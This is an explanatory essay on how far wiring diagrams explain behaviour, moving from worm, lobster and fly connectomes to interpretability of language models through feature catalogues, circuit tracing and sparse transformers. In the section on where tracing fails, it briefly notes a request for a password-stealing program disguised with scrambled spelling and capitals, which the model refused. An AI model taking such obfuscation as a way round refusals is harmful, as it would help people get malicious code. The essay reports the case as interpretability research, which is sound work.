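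There is good evidence that the parcels carry the information their labels describe. Texts that strongly activated the same parcel were more alike in meaning than texts that activated different parcels (average similarity 0.64 versus 0.43). Sun and colleagues also used the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate a parcel most. These predictions were better than those for random groups of features or groups based on neurons, and better than those from labels based only on keywords.

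Sun and colleagues also have evidence that the model uses the parcels. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability reduced the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This comparison is sensible because damaging any part of a model may make it worse. But they had partly relied on the effects of interventions to decide which parcels to link to which capabilities, so the test is independent only to the extent that it uses examples that played no part in that choice.

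The evidence about roles is more limited. When Sun and colleagues changed the activity of individual parcels, the model's output tended to shift in the direction the label suggested. This rules out labels that are entirely wrong, but it doesn't distinguish between similar accounts of what a parcel does. For example, the parcel labelled "contradiction analysis" might compare two statements, or it might respond to words such as "not" and "never", which are common in contradictions. Changing its activity could affect the model's answers about contradictions in either case. A better test would use contradictions without negative words ("The door is open. The door is shut.") and negative sentences that contradict nothing. If the parcel compares statements, suppressing it should affect the model's answers to the first kind but not the second.

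The evidence is weakest for how the parcels are organised. Sun and colleagues took the idea of the four levels from a well-known classification of educational goals. They showed that the descriptions of the parcels at each level resembled the description of that level more than the descriptions of the other levels. This means the classification is consistent, but the test only compares one set of words with another.

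In their other main test, they created artificial two-step reasoning problems and trained some small Pythia models only on these, and others on a mixture that included simpler exercises in finding or recalling a fact. The models trained on the mixture reasoned better, even with the same total number of examples. The result held across several model sizes, with five training runs for each condition. This is good evidence that learning the simpler skill helps a model learn the harder one. But it doesn't show which parts of the model send signals to which, just as knowing that counting helps a child learn addition doesn't show how the parts of the child's brain are connected.

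To show that the levels describe how the model works, someone would have to do what Li and colleagues did with the mice. They could suppress a parcel at a lower level and check whether activity in particular higher-level parcels changed as predicted while activity in others stayed the same. Sun and colleagues have estimated directed connections between parcels in different layers, which suggest which parcels the suppression might affect.

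## What a wiring diagram settles and what it leaves open

Sun and colleagues could only estimate how their parcels connect. Biologists have had a map of the connections between neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, so the worm offers the longest test of how far a wiring diagram can explain behaviour.

The diagram helped biologists sort the worm's 302 neurons into 119 types. It also showed that signals run mainly from sensory neurons, through interneurons, to the motor neurons that drive the muscles. A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and speeds up after one on the tail. To find the neurons responsible, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to choose candidates, killed them with a laser and saw what the worm could no longer do. By 2013, biologists had found that more than 60% of the neuron types played a role in some behaviour.

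The wiring alone would not have been enough, though. The PLM neurons, which detect touch on the tail, have 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response. PLM reaches PVC through two chemical synapses and two gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells. For touch on the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58. Choosing the connections with the most synapses would have missed these links. Most early guesses about how information flows through the worm were wrong. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes wiring diagrams as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but possibly not sufficient.

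### What the microscope misses

An electron micrograph shows that two neurons meet at a synapse, but not how strongly one affects the other. It often doesn't show whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second either, because that depends on the chemicals the first releases and the receptors on the second. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mention a worm neuron, AFD, that has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but excites it because AFD also releases peptides (small protein fragments) that have the opposite effect.

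Neurons also signal outside synapses. The worm has more than 100 neuropeptides, which can drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. These and other neuromodulators can strengthen some connections and silence others. For example, the sensory neuron ADL detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid it, while its gap junctions with the neuron RMG promote gathering with other worms. A neuropeptide receptor can shut down RMG and leave ADL's chemical synapses working. The same circuit therefore supports two opposite behaviours, and the worm's chemical state helps determine which one it shows.

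The diagram also omits each neuron's own electrical properties. Some neurons fire steadily without any input, some fire in bursts, and some fire only when another neuron stops inhibiting them.

### The same diagram with two functions

A pair of neurons is enough to show why the missing numbers matter. Suppose that A and B inhibit each other and that each receives a constant drive of 1. Their activities, a and b, move gradually towards the values given by

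a = [1 − w·b]₊

b = [1 − w·a]₊

where w is the strength of the inhibition and [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero.

If w is 0.5, both neurons settle at 2/3, since 1 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3. A small lead disappears because, when A is ahead by 0.01, the two activities move towards values that differ by only 0.005.

If w is 2, both neurons could in principle stay at 1/3, but that balance is unstable. If A leads by 0.01, the neurons are pulled towards values that differ by 0.02, so the gap widens. A ends up at 1, and B falls silent because 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which is below zero. If B had started slightly ahead, the outcome would have been reversed.

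When the two neurons inhibit each other weakly, they return to the same balance wherever they start. When they inhibit each other strongly, one suppresses the other and the pair stays in that state, with the starting point determining which neuron stays active. The wiring diagram is identical in both cases because it doesn't show connection strength. If it also didn't show whether the connections excite or inhibit, it would fit two neurons that excite each other, which both settle at 2 when the strength is 0.5.

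Sharp, Skinner and Marder did something similar with living cells in 1996. They took two crab neurons that don't normally connect and used a computer to inject the currents that inhibitory synapses would produce. The neurons took turns firing, and the researchers could greatly change the length of each cycle by adjusting either the strength of the artificial synapses or one of the currents inside the cells.

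In an artificial network, w would be one of the weights, so a researcher could simply look it up.

### Many settings, one rhythm

Very different settings of the same wiring diagram can also produce the same function. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small group of neurons that drives part of a lobster's stomach. A pacemaker group fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a set called PY, and the cycle repeats.

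They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven inhibitory synapses. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. The pacemaker and LP each came in five versions, with different electrical properties, and PY came in six. The number of possible circuits is

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

and Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them. About 20% fired in the right order. To apply a stricter test, they measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the range found in the animals.

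These successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neuron versions appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero, which means no connection at all. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which almost always had one of the lower strengths. It is weak in real lobsters too, so simulation correctly showed that this connection has to stay weak, which the diagram could not have revealed.

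A biologist therefore can't work out how strong the synapses are from a recording of the rhythm. The diagram doesn't guarantee the rhythm either, since almost 98% of the settings didn't produce it.

This also makes it risky to average across animals. Suppose a circuit works when exactly one of two synapses is strong. Half of the animals have strengths of 10 and 0, and the rest have 0 and 10. A catalogue of averages would list 5 and 5, a circuit that no animal has and that may not work.

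The simulations show what is possible in a simplified circuit, not necessarily how lobsters differ from each other. A real circuit also has to keep working under many neuromodulators, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out some of their solutions. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary so widely. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) tested the idea in living neurons. Their results support the narrower claim that adjusting the connections can make up for differences in how excitable the cells are.

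### Measuring the signals instead

Randi and colleagues measured how each neuron in the worm's head affects the others, instead of guessing the missing numbers. They bred worms whose neurons fire when light of a certain colour hits them and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron and recorded the rest. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head.

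The results partly agreed with the anatomy. Neurons were more likely to affect each other if they were directly connected, and less likely the longer the shortest path between them. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met a strict standard for a reliable effect, but a large fraction of the directly connected pairs met an equally strict standard for having *no* effect.

A signal can also reach a neuron by indirect routes, so comparing each pair with its own synapses would have been unfair to the diagram. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strengths from the number of synapses and the signs from gene activity, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs that the simulation predicted to have large responses did tend to have larger ones. They measured the overall agreement with

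R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every pair the average response. The simulation scored below 0.

When Randi and colleagues adjusted the guessed strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor. Errors in those guesses were the obvious explanation, but they could not explain all of the mismatch.

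Part of the answer was signalling outside synapses. The team repeated the experiment with mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. Fewer neurons affected each other, and the results agreed somewhat better with the wiring diagram. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron it has no direct connection with, but in the mutants those responses were weak or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, often as quickly as neurons with synapses do.

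The experiment had its own weaknesses. The worms were awake but held still, and the genetic changes had left them much more sluggish than normal. The simulation also rested on assumptions about timing and how neurons respond, so some of the disagreement may come from the simulation rather than the diagram. Randi and colleagues answer that the disagreement is visible without simulation, in neurons that have synapses but no measurable effect, and in RID, which has strong effects but hardly any wiring.

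They also recorded other worms without stimulation to see which neurons tended to be active together. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured signals from the stimulated worms did best. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, a study of the circuit that controls the worm's movement, compares its simulated responses with Randi and colleagues' map.

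Biologists can catalogue at least some of what the original wiring diagram left out. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on gene activity and anatomy with tests of which peptides fit which receptors to produce a draft map of the "wireless" network. Randi and colleagues found that AVD, a neuron type identified from gene activity as a hub for peptide signals, appeared often among their 53 pairs. But a list of possible signals doesn't show which ones matter at a given moment.

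### Filling in the numbers for the fly

The FlyWire project's 2024 map of a fruit fly's brain, whose cells Schlegel and colleagues sorted into types, covers several hundred times as many neurons as the worm's diagram. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, it contains about 50 million chemical synapses. It also includes a predicted transmitter for each neuron, which gives researchers a reasonable guess at whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Nobody has measured signals between every pair of these neurons, so researchers have tried other ways to connect the wiring to behaviour.

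A scientist can sometimes infer a neuron's likely function from its wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, traced the inputs of six types of neuron in the fly's visual system and predicted that these neurons detect the orientation of edges as part of a circuit for seeing shapes. The prediction is specific enough that recordings from the cells could prove it wrong. It also relies on decades of work on other animals, which had shown that orientation detectors exist and how one can be wired.

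Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took a more systematic approach to the part of the visual system that detects motion. Their wiring data came from electron-microscope reconstructions of the optic lobe, the fly's visual centre, that were separate from the FlyWire map. The data gave the connections among 64 types of neuron and the number of synapses in each connection, but not the strength of a synapse or how quickly each neuron responds. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which reduced the unknown numbers from millions to several hundred. They then set these numbers by training the model, as one trains an artificial network, until it could compute the motion in video clips.

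The researchers did not train the model on recordings from flies, so they could use recordings to test it. Turaga, one of the researchers, reports in *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system* that the model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. That is impressive without such training, but we can't tell from the number of studies what proportion of all the predictions were correct.

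The researchers trained the model on motion detection because biologists already knew that this part of the fly's brain does it. They could not have worked out the task from the wiring, and for a region whose purpose nobody knows, they would have had to guess it. In Marr's terms, the wiring data supplied much of the physical level, the researchers supplied the problem, and training produced a way to solve that problem with that wiring.

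Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the whole brain and trained nothing. They gave every neuron the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

τ · dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards its resting value, v_rest, at a speed set by τ. The term g is the input from other neurons. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and v resets. Each time a neuron fires, it changes the input of every neuron it connects to by

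W × number of synapses × sign

The map supplied the number of synapses, and the predicted transmitter supplied the sign. Shiu and colleagues chose a single number, W, for the entire brain.

Even with so little detail, the model worked better than the worm simulation. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons known to take part in feeding. They also used it to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and tested this in real flies. By their count, about nine in ten of the predictions they checked were right. Some were predictions that a neuron would have no effect, which are easier to get right because most neurons have little to do with feeding.

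The worm and fly results don't really conflict, because the researchers set different tests. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether particular neurons would respond or matter in feeding and grooming. Both behaviours have fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. The animals may also differ, as Randi and colleagues point out that drifting peptides may suit a tiny animal like the worm particularly well.

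Questions about the whole brain are harder to answer from the wiring diagram. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes two analyses that differ on how far signals might travel. Counting the steps between neurons shows that almost any two are close together, which suggests that signals could travel widely. But in a model that treats the wiring as a simple system of equations for how activity develops, the neurons divide into small, largely independent groups, and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. The paper leaves the question of how far signals really travel to future experiments that stimulate neurons and measure the effects.

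### How much recording would be enough

Recordings of neural activity might settle what the wiring leaves open. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue that even the best data on connections leave realistic models of spiking neurons underdetermined, and they use known facts about activity to narrow the possibilities.

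Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out how much recording this might take in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand for a brain. A second network, the student, had the same connections but different properties in its individual neurons. When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, its neurons often behaved differently from the teacher's. When they trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons often matched the teacher's too. How many neurons they had to record depended much more on the number of independent patterns in the activity than on the size of the network.

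The two inhibitory neurons show how this can happen. Suppose we know the diagram and the formulas but not w, and we record only neuron A, which settles at 1. Any activity in B would pull A below 1, so B must be silent. We now know the activity of both neurons from the diagram and one recording, but w could still be 1, 2 or 50, so we can't say how much extra drive B would need to become active.

This is encouraging for people who make wiring diagrams, because recording from a few neurons is far easier than measuring every synapse. But the student had a complete diagram and the right kind of equation for its neurons, and biologists have neither for the worm, as RID shows.

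Researchers have begun to combine wiring and recordings on a large scale in mice. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, showed films to a mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. The team then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. For each neuron they could find in both datasets, they knew what it responded to and which other neurons it connected with.

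Neurons that respond to similar things were more likely to connect, even after the researchers allowed for how close the neurons' branches came. The team separated what a neuron responds to, such as a texture, from where in the field of view it responds. Only the first helped predict which of the neurons within reach formed synapses. Finding this general rule about wiring and function required both the recordings and the map. But the rule describes a tendency across many neurons and doesn't explain how the mouse recognises anything. A cubic millimetre is also a small part of a mouse's brain, and many of the neurons in it send and receive signals beyond its edges.

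### The 2026 fly maps

The 2024 fly map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings and is the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told The Transmitter that the earlier maps were "kind of a brain in a vat". In June 2026, she and many colleagues published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a single fly, with around 160,000 neurons.

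Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports the researchers' main conclusion that local circuits near the relevant body parts, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many behaviours. Nobody could have traced these circuits from end to end on a map that stopped at the neck. The evidence is still mainly anatomical, however, and the worm's touch circuit shows that the visible connections aren't always the ones that matter. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, an early version of the study, explains that software traced the neurons and predicted their synapses and transmitters. A neuron counted as proofread once someone had reviewed its main branches.

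In September 2026, another group published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts it at more than 166,000 neurons. Male and female flies court and fight differently, and MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the map as the first to allow a comparison of the sexes down to individual synapses. Neurons that differ between the sexes are sensible places to look for the causes of the different behaviours, so the map is useful even without an understanding of the whole brain. But one male and one female could also differ as individuals, so researchers will need to check their findings in other specimens.

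One of the accompanying studies traced the fly's sense of taste from receptors on its legs, wings and mouthparts to the circuits for swallowing and walking. Inês de Haan Vicente, who worked on it, called the resulting diagram a "hypothesis-generation tool" that suggests which neurons to manipulate.

### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete emulation of a fly's brain was controlling the virtual body.

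Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account that followed the video, describes something more modest.

| Part of the simulation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between neurons in the brain | The FlyWire map |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Predicted transmitters |
| How each neuron responds to its input | The simple rule in Shiu and colleagues' model |
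| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, with little effect on what the fly does |
| Signals from the brain to the body | A few chosen neurons, out of more than 1,000 that run from brain to nerve cord, with their effects set by hand |
| Leg movements during walking | Programs trained to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord | Not included |
| Hunger, learning and hormones | Largely missing |

The simulated brain can therefore influence whether the fly turns, speeds up, grooms or eats. It doesn't compute the leg movements, so the walk, the most lifelike thing in the video, did not come from the wiring diagram. Eon Systems compares this approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine, which is a reasonable way to study steering.

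Eon writes that its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. Others objected to the word "uploaded". Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's advisers, said he had urged the company not to use it without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed standards for judging such claims. Nobody has simulated a whole fly the way people simulated a whole chip from Visual6502's wiring.

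Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington replied with an experiment. *The digital sphinx* describes how they put a network based on the worm's wiring between the senses and muscles of a virtual fly, then trained the connecting parts by trial and error to reproduce a walking fly's movements. The virtual fly walked, even though the wiring came from an animal without legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Brunton as saying that researchers need to be "really careful in interpreting this kind of work".

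The sphinx shows that a realistic walk is no evidence that the brain model behind it is right, because the trained parts can produce the walk. But the sphinx isn't a copy of Eon's system, and it doesn't show that the fly's wiring contributed nothing there. The evidence for the feeding and grooming circuits comes from Shiu and colleagues' experiments on real flies, and the sphinx doesn't affect that evidence.

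Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* also pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had left out the most informative comparison, which was to replace the worm's wiring with random or shuffled connections and see whether the fly walked just as well. One reviewer noted that worms crawl with a rhythm, so their wiring might have supplied something useful. Simulations of flies need the same check. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, an earlier simulation with 20,089 neurons, included a comparison with a shuffled network. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of fly larvae, concludes that the number and strength of a neuron's connections determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines how inputs travel and some of the activity in a brain centre for learning. If that holds for adult flies,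 a simulation with shuffled wiring could look fairly realistic by coarse measures.

Biologists have made more progress on walking by using the wiring diagram to choose experiments. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that one team identified three neurons in the nerve cord that together produce the walking rhythm. A second team combined the wiring diagram with optogenetics to find another candidate circuit, and showed that it keeps up a rhythm without input from the body.

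## From a list of features to an account of a computation in language models

Unlike biologists with a wiring diagram, researchers who study a language model know the strength of every connection between its neurons. But they catalogue features rather than neurons, so they have to calculate how the features connect before they can explain how the features work together. This step would be unnecessary if a complete list of features described everything the model does, as some plans for AI safety have assumed.

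### Rules that no feature states

There is good evidence for the weak form of the feature hypothesis, which is that many of the quantities a network uses are directions in its activity. The strong form is that *all* of them are, and that each has a simple meaning, so a long enough list would describe the model completely. Researchers rarely defend the strong form outright, but anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one for danger relies on it.

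The main objection is that a system can follow a rule without representing it. A chess program probably needs some representation of the board, but it doesn't need a stored statement of how knights move. Even if it had one, it would need machinery to apply it. If that machinery worked by consulting a second statement, something would have to apply that one too, so eventually some part of the system must follow a rule without consulting a statement of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A goal could also be tacit. A bacterium behaves much as if it aimed to leave as many descendants as possible, though probably nothing inside it represents that aim.

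A very small network has the same property. Suppose that its inputs are two positive numbers, a and b, and that it has three features:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = a, h₃ = b

The sum h₁ + h₃ is always the larger of the two numbers, and the difference h₂ − h₁ is always the smaller. If a is 5 and b is 3, for example, h₁ is 2, so the sum is 5 and the difference is 3. Correct labels for the three features would be "how far a exceeds b", "a" and "b" whether the network picks the larger number or the smaller, because only the weights leading out of the features differ.

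The best reply is that a list of features is not enough, but a catalogue that also included their connections could explain the computation. Someone who knows the three features and the outgoing weights knows which rule the network follows, even though no feature represents that rule. This reply works only if the intermediate steps are features that people can describe. A variable that counts how often a program has repeated a loop has a clear job, but it may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Researchers have to try tracing real computations to find out how common such features are in language models.

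### How circuit tracing works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for getting from a list of features to an account of a computation. The researchers applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. In these models, attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token using large numbers of neurons. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results to it.

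The researchers first built a substitute for the MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder would not do, because it describes the activity at one point without showing how a layer turned its input into its output. They used a transcoder instead, which reads a layer's input and predicts its output. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

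a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_m = D_1→m a_1 + D_2→m a_2 + … + D_m→m a_m

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k is the activity of the features that read from it, and ŷ_m is the predicted output of layer m. The matrices E map the residual stream to the features, and the matrices D map the features to the predicted outputs. JumpReLU works like ReLU but also sets small positive values to zero. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate predictions and penalises feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token.

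The cross-layer design makes the results easier to read. On an analogy that called for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But if the original model does build up the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer, the cross-layer version hides this.

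On its own, the substitute only roughly copies the original model. The largest substitute for the small model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues record the difference between each layer's real output and the substitute's prediction, and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute then reproduces the original's output exactly. This match is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the corrections would guarantee it even for a very poor substitute.

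With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_s→t

The first term is the activity of feature s. The second adds up all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. A feature's total input is the sum of the effects it receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" fires when its input exceeds 3. It gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for saying a capital, and 0.3 from an error node. The total is 3.5, so it fires. If either the "Texas" feature or the capital feature had been inactive, the total would have been below 3 and it would not have fired.

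These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes that matter least. It turns the effects on each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs, and puts the shares into a table A. The total influence of each node on every other is then

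B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In one prompt, the model has to form the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one unit. A feature's group can therefore depend on what the researchers are trying to explain. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

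Finally, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. This step is essential because the earlier steps describe only the substitute.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin in this kind of sentence.

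The graph showed both a main route through Texas and direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. On the main route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that make the model say the name of a capital. Both groups then promoted features for saying "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by pushing the activity of each group of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Some of the agreement between the graph and the features' responses follows automatically from how the interventions work, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the changes in the model's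 answer.

In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The swap doesn't show how much the memorised link contributes when nobody intervenes.

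Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku rhymes. When it wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed how likely the model was to end the line with each word, but doing the same at other tokens had no effect. The label "rabbit" is correct, but a reader couldn't learn from it that the feature can serve as a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

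### Addition without an addition feature

Arithmetic gives the clearest answer to the objection about tacit rules. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could run them all and see when each feature fires. For 36 + 59, one path through Haiku estimates the size of the answer and another finds its last digit. A feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together with features for a sum of roughly 92, it produces 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers, and none represents a rule for adding.

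The connections also explain why the model needs the step in the middle. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second, and it fires if the total is above some threshold, which we can set to zero. So

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because each side adds up the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" must have a positive input for both pairs on the left. At least one of the inputs on the right must then be positive too, and the feature will wrongly fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't detect a sum in a single step. It first needs features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9.

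Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit from the real sum. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues also admit that when they had only examples of ordinary text, they mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, which would wrongly include 7 + 8.

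### Where the tracing fails

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is the error nodes, which have no explanation. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder trained on the small model and 21.7% for the largest one trained on Haiku. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. In another case, Haiku refused a request for a program to steal passwords, which the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could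 not tell what had caused the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work because unusual prompts often matter there.

Another gap comes from copying the attention patterns. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking the correct option, but did not show how the model determined which option was correct.

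Each graph also covers a single prompt. The transcoder has weights that stay the same for every prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues compare to a connectome. But millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, and such a weight has no effect. Emphasizing connections between features that are often active together removes many of these meaningless connections, but it also hides cases in which one feature reliably suppresses another, because those two are rarely active together.

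Inactive features are a problem for the graphs too, which by default include only active ones. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher has to explain why those features were inactive. Feature splitting makes it even harder to generalise from one prompt to others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all of them.

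### What later work has improved

Researchers have made the most progress on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add this information to the graphs. In the Aunt Sally case, the missing explanation is that the current word, "Aunt", matches the word before "Sally". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the scores that determine attention into contributions from interpretable parts and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. The website Neuronpedia now offers a tool for making graphs that include attention.

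The problem isn't solved, partly because several attention heads can perform one function together, which complicates the explanations. As recently as May 2026, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues) introduced a tool to help researchers work out what individual heads do.

Other researchers can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of publicly available models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that the method can find interesting structure, but reports hints that a transcoder may break a computation up differently from the model. Explaining attention patterns doesn't remove the error nodes, and an attribution graph still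 describes only one prompt.

### Training a model to be readable

An alternative is to train a model that can be studied without a substitute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

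The researchers then gave the model 20 simple tasks in which it had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm held as many units as possible at their average activity while keeping performance at a set level. The circuits that remained had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, since the model could still do the task with everything else held at its average, and necessary, since performance fell sharply when the researchers removed only the circuit.

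One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

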